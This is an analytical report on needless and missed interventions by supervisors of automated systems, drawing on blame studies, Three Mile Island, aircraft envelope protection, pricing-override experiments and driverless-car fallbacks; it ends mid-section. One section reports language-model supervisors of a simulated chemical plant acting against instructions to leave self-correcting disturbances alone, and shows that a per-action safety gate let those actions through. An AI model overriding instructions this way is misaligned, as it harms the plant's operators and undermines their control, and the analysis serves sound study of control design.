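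Supervisors who stand by get little protection from blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues report five studies in which people blamed the human more than the car when both erred, by between less than three points and about 17. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a driver who failed to take over when a car suddenly requested it. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame the driver less for that reason.

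These ratings all concern crashes, but most needless interventions have no dramatic result. People may not notice when a monitor calls about a car that would soon have driven off, but a queue behind a stuck car is hard to miss. Supervisors may therefore expect less blame overall if they step in often, even if people blame a harmful intervention more severely than a failure to intervene.

In the earlier example, a call took one unit of effort and leaving a stuck car caused a loss of ten, so calling was worthwhile for the system only when the chance that a car was stuck exceeded 10%. If the monitor bears only a tenth of the effort but answers for the full loss, their threshold is 0.1/10, or 1%. Suppose one stationary car in fifty is stuck. Over a hundred cars, calling every time takes ten units of the monitor's effort, while never calling leaves them answering for a loss of twenty. The monitor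 therefore does better by calling every time, even though the system uses a hundred units of effort to avoid that loss of twenty.

The same reasoning may also explain why goalkeepers jump. Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* suggests that jumping may be the best way to avoid blame from coaches, teammates and spectators, even if it isn't the best way to stop the ball. If so, keepers should stay in the centre more often when nobody is watching, whereas an audience should make less difference if they jump to avoid their own regret.

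Managers may also blame an operator for a sound decision that turns out badly. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where sensors report when any of 30 milk containers is empty and the operator then presses a button to wash it. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty, and the wash ruins the milk. An operator who suspects a false alert can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes. Because the operator approves each wash, an unnecessary check is closer to a needless refusal than to a needless intervention, but the incentives are similar.

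Washing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 in lost production. An operator should therefore check only when the chance of a false alert is above 750/(750 + 5,040), or 13%. Operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. But only about one in 3,900 alerts is false, so even with that accuracy, only 0.2% of the alerts they suspected would be false. Checking every suspicious alert would mean about 390 checks a month, at a cost of roughly 290,000 shekels, for a 90% chance of saving 5,040.

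The researchers then asked five people at the dairy to judge a case in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the decision was mostly correct, while the other four, including the finance and quality managers, put all or nearly all the responsibility on the operator in the case. The shift supervisor said the operator should have consulted him, since in the story the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier. A phone call takes less effort than a climb, but the operator could hardly make one for each of the 144 alerts that arrive on an average day.

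Five people are too few to show how managers generally react, and the study did not measure whether blame led operators to make unnecessary checks. Blame would probably have to be severe to have that effect, because an operator with a suspicious alert gains personally from checking only if being blamed for ruined milk is more than about 440 times as bad as a wasted climb.

Accountability can also improve supervision. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the researchers' demands for accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported benefits among people who felt accountable.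 Both studies were about errors caused by relying on automation, so they don't show whether the extra care led to needless takeovers.

### Not knowing that the machine can recover

Supervisors may intervene needlessly because they do not know that a machine can recover on its own. If so, needless interventions should occur mostly when the machine faces problems it usually solves, and they should become less common once supervisors have seen it recover. The early interventions by novices in the simulated tunnels fit this explanation, as does the improvement in expert search operators' opinions of their robots after watching them work alone. Neither experiment tested this explanation separately from confidence or skill.

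Supervisors who overestimate how often a system needs help may find the mistake hard to correct. Suppose one stationary car in fifty is stuck. A supervisor who believes the figure is one in a thousand, and always waits, will see stuck cars and revise the estimate upwards. A supervisor who believes it is one in five, and calls about every car, never sees one drive off unaided, so the estimate stays too high unless the operators who answer the calls report what they found. Even if supervisors start with mistakes in both directions, the ones that cause needless calls will last longer.

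Explaining a machine's faults can restore people's trust in it, sometimes more than is warranted. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why an aid might err. Learning this also made them rely more on aids when that reliance was unwarranted. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that misunderstanding a system's capabilities or limits contributes significantly to harm. People who overestimate a machine's ability to recover will wait too long to step in.

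### When people hold back

Omission bias, a preference for inaction, predicts missed interventions. In experiments by Ritov and Baron, people judged harmful actions more severely than failures to act that did as much harm or more. The blame ratings from the first two crash studies follow the same pattern. Norm theory accounts for both omission bias and action bias, so researchers can't use it to predict which way supervisors will err until they establish what supervisors consider normal.

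People may also fail to intervene because they defer to automation, even if they have no preference for inaction. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of their benefit. Both distrust and excessive trust can do damage in the same industry, or even with the same machine at different times.

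*Automation*, a report from Skitka's research group, compared people doing the same tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid caused people to miss some events it failed to flag, but their overall accuracy was still higher, at 89% compared with 84% for those without it. Urging supervisors to distrust a machine like this could prevent some missed interventions but still make results worse.

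The conditions that favour each error follow from these causes, although no single experiment has compared them all. People are more likely to step in too soon after a recent visible failure, when they are confident in their own skill, or when intervening takes little effort. They are more likely to miss a needed intervention after a long run of reliable operation, because people who trust a machine watch it less closely. They may also hold back when they are unsure what an intervention will do, as in the Dutch steelworks. A monitor who can hand over a car with one click, and who hears complaints only about blocked roads, has good reason to hand over early. A ship's officer on a quiet night is more likely to leave the navigation system alone, particularly if changing course by hand would mean explaining the decision to the captain.

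## Do limits on what the supervisor may do reduce needless intervention?

Limits on supervisors can reduce the harm from needless interventions when they block interventions that are predictably bad. The best evidence comes from retailers that tested what happened when managers' overrides of pricing and planning software did not take effect. There is less evidence from control rooms, cockpits and vehicles, and it consists mostly of accident investigations and the rules that followed them. These suggest what a limit might have prevented, but not how often supervisors now intervene.

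### How the limits work

A delay makes a command wait for a set time before it takes effect, and cancels it if the problem clears up first. Suppose a monitor's call about a stationary car goes through after 30 seconds unless the car drives off. As before, *p* is the probability that the car is stuck, *c* is the cost of a needless call and *L* is the loss from delaying a needed one. If a share *q* of the cars that are not stuck drive off within the 30 seconds, the delay is worthwhile when

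(1 − p)qc > pL

If one in five cars is stuck and three-quarters of the others drive off in time, the delay saves 0.6*c* per call on average and loses 0.2*L*, so it is worthwhile if *L* is less than three times *c*. It is worthwhile on the quiet street in the earlier example, where *L* was half of *c*, but not with an ambulance waiting, where *L* was six times *c*. A fixed delay applies in both situations, so designers need to exempt urgent cases.

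If nothing can cancel the command, a delay only slows control. In the swarm experiment by Walker and colleagues, people gave fewer commands when there was a delay, but they also found fewer targets.

A minimum interval between commands gives the supervisor time to collect evidence, but it may not help if the supervisor ignores that evidence. With Deming's funnel, correcting every miss doubled the variance. Suppose the person may move the funnel only after every tenth marble, but still corrects for the last miss alone. The move carries that marble's random error into all of the next ten drops, and the variance is still 2σ². To reduce the variance, the person has to correct for the average of the ten misses instead.

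A budget limits the total number of interventions, so using one gives up *v*, the value of keeping it for later. The supervisor should step in only if pB − (1 − p)c is greater than *v*, which raises the threshold for *p* from c/(c + B) to (c + v)/(c + B). With *c* at 1 and *B* at 9, a *v* of 2 raises it from 10% to 30%. The budget can run out before a serious problem arises, as it did for people who used their only waypoint early in the simulated tunnels.

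A cap limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. With the funnel, small needless corrections did little damage. But a cap slows down needed corrections too. If the funnel is ten centimetres off and the cap is two centimetres, correcting it takes at least five moves. Caps are also less suited to all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a monitor sends an operator to a car.

A gate checks each command before it takes effect. Suppose it blocks a share *g* of needless interventions and a share *m* of needed ones. It improves results when

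(1 − p)gc > pmB

With *p* at 0.2, *c* at 1 and *B* at 9, a gate that blocks 80% of the needless interventions saves 0.64 per command. If it also blocks 10% of the needed ones, it loses 0.18, for a net gain of 0.46. If it blocks half of them, it loses 0.9, for a net loss of 0.26. A gate that uses only the evidence the supervisor uses can only raise the threshold for intervening. That helps if the supervisor intervenes too readily, but to separate needed from needless interventions any better, the gate must use evidence that the supervisor lacks or has ignored.

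It also matters what the gate checks for. Many check whether a command is safe, which is different from checking whether anyone needs it.

| | The command looks safe | The command looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The system should cope if left alone** | A safety check allows it, but a check for need blocks it | Both checks block it |
| **The system should fail if left alone** | Both checks allow it | A safety check blocks it, but a check for need allows it |

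Ordinary needless interventions, such as a call about a car that is letting out a passenger, belong in the top left cell, and a safety check blocks none of them.

Finally, a system can treat the supervisor's input as advice, which it checks against its own sensors and rules and may decline. This works badly when the supervisor steps in because the machine has misjudged the situation, which is one reason an emergency stop command may need different treatment.

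### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a safety system that was working. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a pump failure raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

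Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that helps control the pressure of the cooling water. They were used to keeping this level within limits. When it rose, they feared that the system would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the system was losing water. Pockets of steam had formed elsewhere in it, so a high reading in the pressurizer did not mean that there was enough water around the reactor core. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the damage would not have occurred if the operators had left the emergency flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

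The crew made a harmful intervention when it cut the flow, and missed a needed one when it failed to close a second valve, which would have stopped the leak. Misleading instruments contributed to both errors. A limit on cutting the flow could have prevented the first error and the resulting damage to the core, but it would not have helped anyone find the leak.

The commission accepted that the operators had made the accident much worse, but did not regard "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It also blamed poor training and confusing procedures, and found that the industry had ignored a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency flow because the pressurizer level was rising. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew shut off the leak after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious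 happened. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, then urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none when the accident happened 13 months later. Roger Mattson, a director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), testified that people in the field had thought of the operator as "a force for good". Designers who assume that operators can only help have no reason to ask which interventions might do harm.

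### Rules on when operators may stop a safety system

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. If low pressure had triggered the emergency flow, operators had to keep it running until either both low-pressure pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or the emergency flow had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. If they then stopped the flow and could not maintain the 50-degree margin, they had to restart it.

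The rule combines a minimum time with a condition, and it would have applied at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's preliminary chronology, the emergency flow began about two minutes into the accident. Operators stopped one pump after it had run for roughly two and a half minutes and another after eight and a half. Between 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the water was at its boiling point, so there was no margin below boiling. The rule also based the decision on temperature and pressure, which were better evidence than the operators had used, and the bulletin told plants to train operators not to trust the pressurizer level alone. A 20-minute wait without the temperature check would only have delayed the mistake.

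The first version went too far in one respect, because pumping in cold water for too long at high pressure can endanger the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. On April 21, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) therefore allowed operators to override a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the vessel. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* used the same wording for reactors from another manufacturer, and *Bulletin 79-08* gave a similar instruction for boiling-water reactors, which have a different design. Between the first version and these bulletins, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06* (1979), dated April 11, had been looser, saying only that operators should not override safety systems "without careful review of plant conditions".

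The wordings leave different amounts to judgement. Requiring "careful review" would probably not have stopped the crew at Three Mile Island, who thought they were reading the plant correctly. The exception for unsafe conditions has a similar weakness, because the crew cut the flow to protect the plant from a danger they believed was real. The temperature condition is stricter because operators can check it against a number, but it still depends on working instruments and on someone having foreseen the situation where it applies.

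All of these instructions changed what operators were supposed to do, but none required a device that would physically prevent operators from turning off the pumps. The bulletins also give no count of overrides before and after the rules, so they aren't evidence that the rules made needless intervention less common.

Later reactor designs reduced the need for operators to act quickly. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, from the NRC's evaluation of the AP1000, a reactor that relies on passive systems for emergency cooling, cites an industry requirement that such systems work for 72 hours after an accident begins without operator action or help from outside the plant. After that, other equipment may have to refill them or take over the cooling. Meeting this requirement makes *L*, the loss from waiting in the earlier formula, much smaller without forbidding operators to act, so a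 crew with confusing instruments has less reason to act before it understands them.

The benefit depends on the passive systems working as intended. When the NRC certified the design, a member of the public objected that it relied on them too much. The NRC disagreed, citing tests it had required to show that the systems would perform as predicted (Federal Register, 2006). Those tests are evidence about whether it is safe for crews to wait, but not about whether they would.

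### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

In modern airliners, software limits how far a pilot's commands can push the aircraft. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which the aircraft flies safely. In normal operation, the computers of an Airbus A320 prevent the pilot from banking more steeply than 67 degrees or pulling up so hard that the wings stall. In a Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough.

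A hard limit helps most when the pilot is busy and the sensors are right. After an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft's protections had allowed the captain to pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall. He could get the most lift available without having to judge exactly where the limit was.

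Wrong sensor data can make the same protection work against the pilot. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight computers responded by pushing the nose down, which injured more than 100 people. The captain pulled back at once, but said that the aircraft did not seem to respond at first. He had correctly seen that something was wrong, but the limit briefly kept him from correcting it.

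Soft limits leave room for an emergency that designers did not expect. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control and fell about 30,000 feet before recovering. The pull-out reached about 5 *g*, five times the normal force of gravity and twice what the A320's software allows. It damaged the aircraft, but the crew landed it. A hard limit might not have killed them, though, because the software might have prevented the dive, or a gentler pull might have been enough.

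We can learn about the size of commands from these accidents, but very little about how often pilots intervene when they don't need to. Neither maker's limits would prevent a pilot from switching off the autopilot for no good reason and then flying well inside the envelope. Envelope protection makes the worst commands less harmful but doesn't affect everyday needless ones.

### Advice that a driverless car can refuse

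Waymo's remote agents give advice only when a car requests it, so they have few opportunities to intervene out of impatience. But the car then determines when a person gets involved, and it may request advice it doesn't need.

The car may also reject the advice, but it cannot always detect when the advice is wrong. In Austin, a Waymo car accepted an agent's wrong answer about a school bus's signals and drove past the bus. If a car requests help because it cannot resolve a question itself, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Rejecting advice is most useful when the advice conflicts with something the car can measure, such as when a suggested path runs into a wall.

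A designer could make the check stricter for instructions that would be more dangerous if wrong. The car might accept an instruction to stay where it is from one agent but require a second opinion before driving past a school bus. That would reduce the most dangerous mistakes but make the wait longer. It is hard to say how much it would help, because companies have published little about remote assistance. Waymo's description of its system, for example, gives no figure for how often its cars reject advice.

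### Blocking managers' overrides

Retailers have produced better evidence, because they can block thousands of overrides at random and measure the profit. The online fashion retailer Zalando uses software to set most of its prices. Managers who specialise in one type of clothing can override it with a larger discount. They may know about a trend that the software has missed, but they choose one discount for all countries, while the software sets prices for each country separately.

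*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company secretly discarded some of these overrides. In the first, software ranked the proposed discounts by how much profit margin they were likely to gain or lose compared with its own price. The worse half covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and for 15 days the researchers blocked those overrides in a randomly chosen treatment group. The second experiment covered around 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days. The table shows the effects on products for which managers had proposed a discount.

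| Effect of blocking | Worse half of overrides | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The average in the second experiment combines two opposite effects. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, though this time the increase was not statistically significant. A ban on overrides therefore excluded useful knowledge along with the mistakes, while a selective gate could keep much of that knowledge. The gate added information by using forecasts for each country, which the managers' uniform discounts did not reflect.

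The 237% needs some caution because it is a percentage of a small number. The discounted products earned little, and the managers' prices were losing money on one half of them. A 15-day trial may also miss part of the cost. Managers sometimes discount clothes to clear excess stock, and coats that go unsold in March may be worth much less by May. The 60% fall in revenue suggests that a lot of stock stayed in the warehouse.

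The managers did not know that the company was blocking their decisions. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how people would respond if they knew. They might learn from the rejections and propose better discounts. They might also take less care because they expect the software to catch their mistakes, or propose larger changes in the hope that some get through.

Results were also mixed in an experiment at a car-parts retailer, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). Merchants who could override a data-driven planning tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profit on products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but raised it on products whose sales were still growing. A plausible reason is that the software learns from past sales, and newer products have fewer of them.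 If so, good limits on overrides would be stricter where the software has more relevant data.

Software can also go badly wrong when nobody can correct it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone looking at those prices could have seen the error, but a gate that relied on the software's own forecasts might have blocked the correction.

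Price changes also differ from interventions in a plant or a vehicle because a bad discount costs money over days, and a manager can reverse it the next week. Zalando could therefore learn from blocking thousands of overrides, some of which turned out to be good, whereas a nuclear plant could not run that experiment.

### Small adjustments and fewer prompts

People may refuse to use a system if a gate rejects their decisions outright. A cap on the size of changes seems to avoid this problem. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

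In the first study, 32% of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and to 73% when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. In the second study, 47% chose the model when they could change nothing, compared with 68% when the cap was two points and 71% when it was five or ten. People changed the forecasts by less than the cap allowed, averaging five points with a cap of ten and 1.3 points with a cap of two.

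In the third study, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts in the second round were wrong by 17.90 points on average with a ten-point cap on adjustments and by 20.25 without one. People who relied only on their own judgement were wrong by 24.50. Since participants chose their method, these groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly decided who was offered the capped method and who the uncapped one, and the groups offered the cap did better overall. Participants were about as satisfied with a cap as without one.

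The cap made participants' adjustments smaller but not useful. People who used the model's forecasts unchanged had an average error of 18.20, which was not significantly different from the error with a cap. Much of the adjustment was therefore needless, and the cap kept it from doing much damage. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight cap may reduce accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. A supervisor who sees smoke, for example, needs to make a larger change than a 2% cap allows.

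Designers can also leave the supervisor's powers unchanged and prompt the supervisor less often. Cummings, Clare and Hart had found that frequent prompts to consider new plans could lower performance. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 people set the rate of prompts themselves. Each person completed three 15-minute missions in which a group of simulated vehicles searched for targets. The prompts initially came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could use a dial to choose any interval from one second to six minutes or turn the prompts off.

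Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%), but the starting rate still influenced them strongly. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds for those who started at 30, 45 for those who started at 45, and 93 for those who started at 120. Missions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, had reported that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they started, but the medians in the later paper fit that conclusion poorly. These medians suggest that many people accept whatever rate the designer picks, so the designer still needs to pick a good one even when operators have a dial.

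This experiment did not limit commands, since operators could ask for a new plan whenever they wanted. Replanning meant comparing the software's proposal with the current plan, which they could then keep. The slower prompts may have helped by leaving people more time for their other work, without preventing any needless intervention. It is also unclear how much replanning was too much. Maere and Clare found that more replanning led to more targets being destroyed but poorer tracking, so the best rate depends on whether destroying targets or tracking them matters more.

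### AI supervisors of a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed test of several limits together is in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), which used language models to supervise a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers use to test control systems. Ordinary automatic controllers operated the valves. The model supervising them could change settings, switch on additional controls, start a prepared procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing.

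The models worked under almost every kind of limit. They could make at most 12 decisions in 48 simulated hours, at least 15 minutes apart. They also had caps on the size of each change, minimum times between changes and a budget for actions. Accepted actions took effect after three minutes, to represent the time needed to decide. A program compared simulations of the next six hours with and without the proposed action. It rejected any action that would cause a shutdown, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or reduce an already thin margin of pressure or temperature.

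In five of the 13 scenarios, the ordinary controllers kept the plant within its limits for the full 48 hours without help. Each scenario ran three times with each of four model set-ups, giving 60 episodes in which the right decision was to do nothing. The models acted in 40 of them. Claude Sonnet-5 acted in nine of its 15 episodes when set to reason at length and in seven of 15 when set to reason briefly, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each acted in 12 of 15. A simple nine-rule script acted in four of 15.

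The models had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone. They also received a six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The forecast started from the exact state of the simulated plant and accounted for the disturbance under way, so poor information cannot explain the extra actions.

The safety check did not prevent needless interventions because most of them were safe. The plant normally runs at about 2,705 kilopascals and shuts down at 3,000, which leaves a margin of about 295. An action failed the check for low pressure margin only if it would leave less than 25 kilopascals, so a pointless change that used up 200 would still pass. Over 468 decisions by Sonnet-5 at the higher setting, the six-hour simulation rejected no actions, and the other checks rejected three for being slightly too large. When Alhazmi turned off all the checks, the plant kept running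 in all 39 of that model's episodes. The limit on the number of decisions also had little effect, since the models took only two to four actions per episode on average.

In one of the 40 cases, intervening did real damage. The mixture of chemicals entering the plant was varying at random, which the ordinary controllers could handle, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a complicated fault and made five changes in under six hours. Each change passed the check, but together they caused a slow swing in the liquid levels that emptied one of the vessels and shut the plant down about seven hours after the last change. The check covered only one action at a time and only the next six hours.

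The other 39 may not all have been needless in the strict sense of leaving the outcome no better, because Alhazmi counted any action in these episodes as unnecessary, even if it might have increased production. The comparison with the script is also weaker evidence for simple rules than it appears, because in a larger set of scenarios, which the language models did not face, the script acted in 78 of 135 episodes that needed no action, or 58%.

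Alhazmi recommends a gate that blocks any action when the forecast shows the plant staying within its safety limits and production targets on its own. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four scenarios, the share of time the model ran the plant without a handover to a human operator fell from 1.00 without the gate to 0.41 with a cautious version of it. The pilot results do not include how many needless actions the gate prevented or how many of the handovers were justified, so we can't tell whether the gate was worth the additional handovers.

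These results are not evidence about human supervisors, because the study had no human comparison group and a language model may act for reasons unrelated to boredom, blame or confidence in its own skill. The study does show a design fault in the limits that would exist whoever gave the commands, since a check that passes every safe action will also pass a person's needless ones. The pilot shows a further difficulty with using such a gate, because handing over to a person 59% of the time returns most of the decisions to a human operator, who may also step in when the plant needs nothing.

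## Do limits on the autonomous system make waiting safer?

Designers can also limit the machine, without changing the supervisor's powers, so that an unnoticed failure does less harm. This approach, called containment, lowers *B*, the loss that a needed intervention avoids, and so raises the intervention threshold, c/(c + B).

In the earlier example, the system fails in 5% of cases and the supervisor has weak evidence (*d′* = 0.5). If containment cuts *B* from 30 to 10 times *c*, the threshold for intervening rises from 3.2% to 9.1%, and an ideal supervisor intervenes in about 7% of cases instead of about 75%. Waiting is then usually the better choice, even though the supervisor's evidence has not improved.

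An ideal supervisor will then miss 85% of failures instead of 12%, which is acceptable only because each missed failure does a third as much harm. The table shows the total harm in 100 cases, counting *c* for each needless intervention and *B* for each missed failure.

| | Failures are contained (*B* = 10*c*) | Failures are not contained (*B* = 30*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor steps in 75% of the time** | 77*c* | 89*c* |
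| **Supervisor steps in 7% of the time** | 48*c* | 133*c* |

If the supervisor's habits stay the same, containment reduces the harm only from 89*c* to 77*c*. Most of the benefit comes from supervisors stepping in less. The formula shows what supervisors should do once failures are contained, but not whether they will do it.

### Restricting actions and places

The simplest limits rule out dangerous actions or places. Halving a robot's top speed cuts the energy of a collision at that speed to a quarter and the braking distance to about a quarter. Designers can also keep a vehicle to roads where its failures are manageable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the area where people may drive a vehicle remotely on what the vehicle can do by itself if something goes wrong. On that principle, a car that can only brake in its lane when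 it loses its connection should stay off roads where a stationary car is a serious hazard.

Fixed limits have to suit the worst situation the machine will encounter, so a speed limit set for a crowded warehouse aisle is needlessly slow in an empty one.

### A simple controller as backup

Run-time assurance instead checks the machine's commands against its current situation. It resembles the gates on supervisors' commands, but it also replaces a rejected command with a safe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes several versions. The best known is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

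A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that engineers can't fully verify, and a simple backup controller that they can. A decision program chooses which one controls the machine, and the choice depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in an unrecoverable state, even though it hasn't crashed yet.

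Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs v²/(2a), or 4 metres, to stop. Ten times a second, the complex controller proposes a command and the decision program predicts where that command would take the cart. At 4.5 metres from the wall, the program accepts a command to hold that speed, because the cart will still be 4.1 metres away. The next such command would bring the cart to 3.7 metres, so the program rejects it and the backup controller brakes, stopping the cart 10 centimetres from the wall.

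This works however badly the complex controller behaves, because each accepted command leads to a state from which the cart can still stop. When a machine is too complicated for engineers to work out all the recoverable states in advance, the program can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and accept the command only if the simulation ends safely.

Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out parts. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval, but requiring approval gives the supervisor another task.

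The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the sensors and the model of the machine. If the cart's distance reading can be wrong by half a metre, the cart has to start braking half a metre sooner and will sometimes brake unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly argues that safe and useful switching depends on how designers estimate the recoverable region. The same trade-off between missed failures and needless interventions applies to the machine as to a supervisor, but the machine can wait longer before acting because its sensors are on board.

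Some US fighter jets carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times telling him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up. Here the human pilot had the role of the complex controller.

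Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason to avoid needless recoveries, since one pilot thought a single false one would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers treated an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. A remote supervisor could not wait that long, because a half-second signal delay each way would use up a second, not counting the person's reaction time.

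### Stopping automatically

Driverless cars often fall back on stopping. Engineers call the intended state a minimal risk condition, typically a standstill at the roadside with the hazard lights on. A safe stop gives the supervisor time to get better information. But stopping is not safe for every machine, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

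A stop can also become dangerous later. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that a car on the shoulder may have to move again when the traffic changes, so someone still has to decide what to do after the stop. The paper concludes that remote and on-site intervention seem indispensable while automated vehicles are being introduced.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) reviews public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. The review covers only incidents that attracted attention, so we can't tell from it how often stopping does harm. But these cases suggest that an automatic stop often only delays the need for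 intervention, because although stopping immediately lowers the risk of a collision, a vehicle blocking the road does more harm the longer it stays there.

Cautious machines can also create work for supervisors. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some stationary robotaxis were blocking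 others, so the order in which people freed them could matter.

A single request for confirmation takes little effort to answer, but many at once can create long waits. Suppose 70 remote agents, the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, each take 30 seconds to answer a request. They can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait more than four minutes for an answer. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. After the outage, it began giving cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

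False fallbacks can cancel the effect of containment on the supervisor's decision. In the earlier example, containment raised the threshold to 9.1%. If the same limits make machines get stuck more often, raising the share that need help from 5% to 10%, a supervisor with no other evidence should step in every time.

### Handing over at defined points

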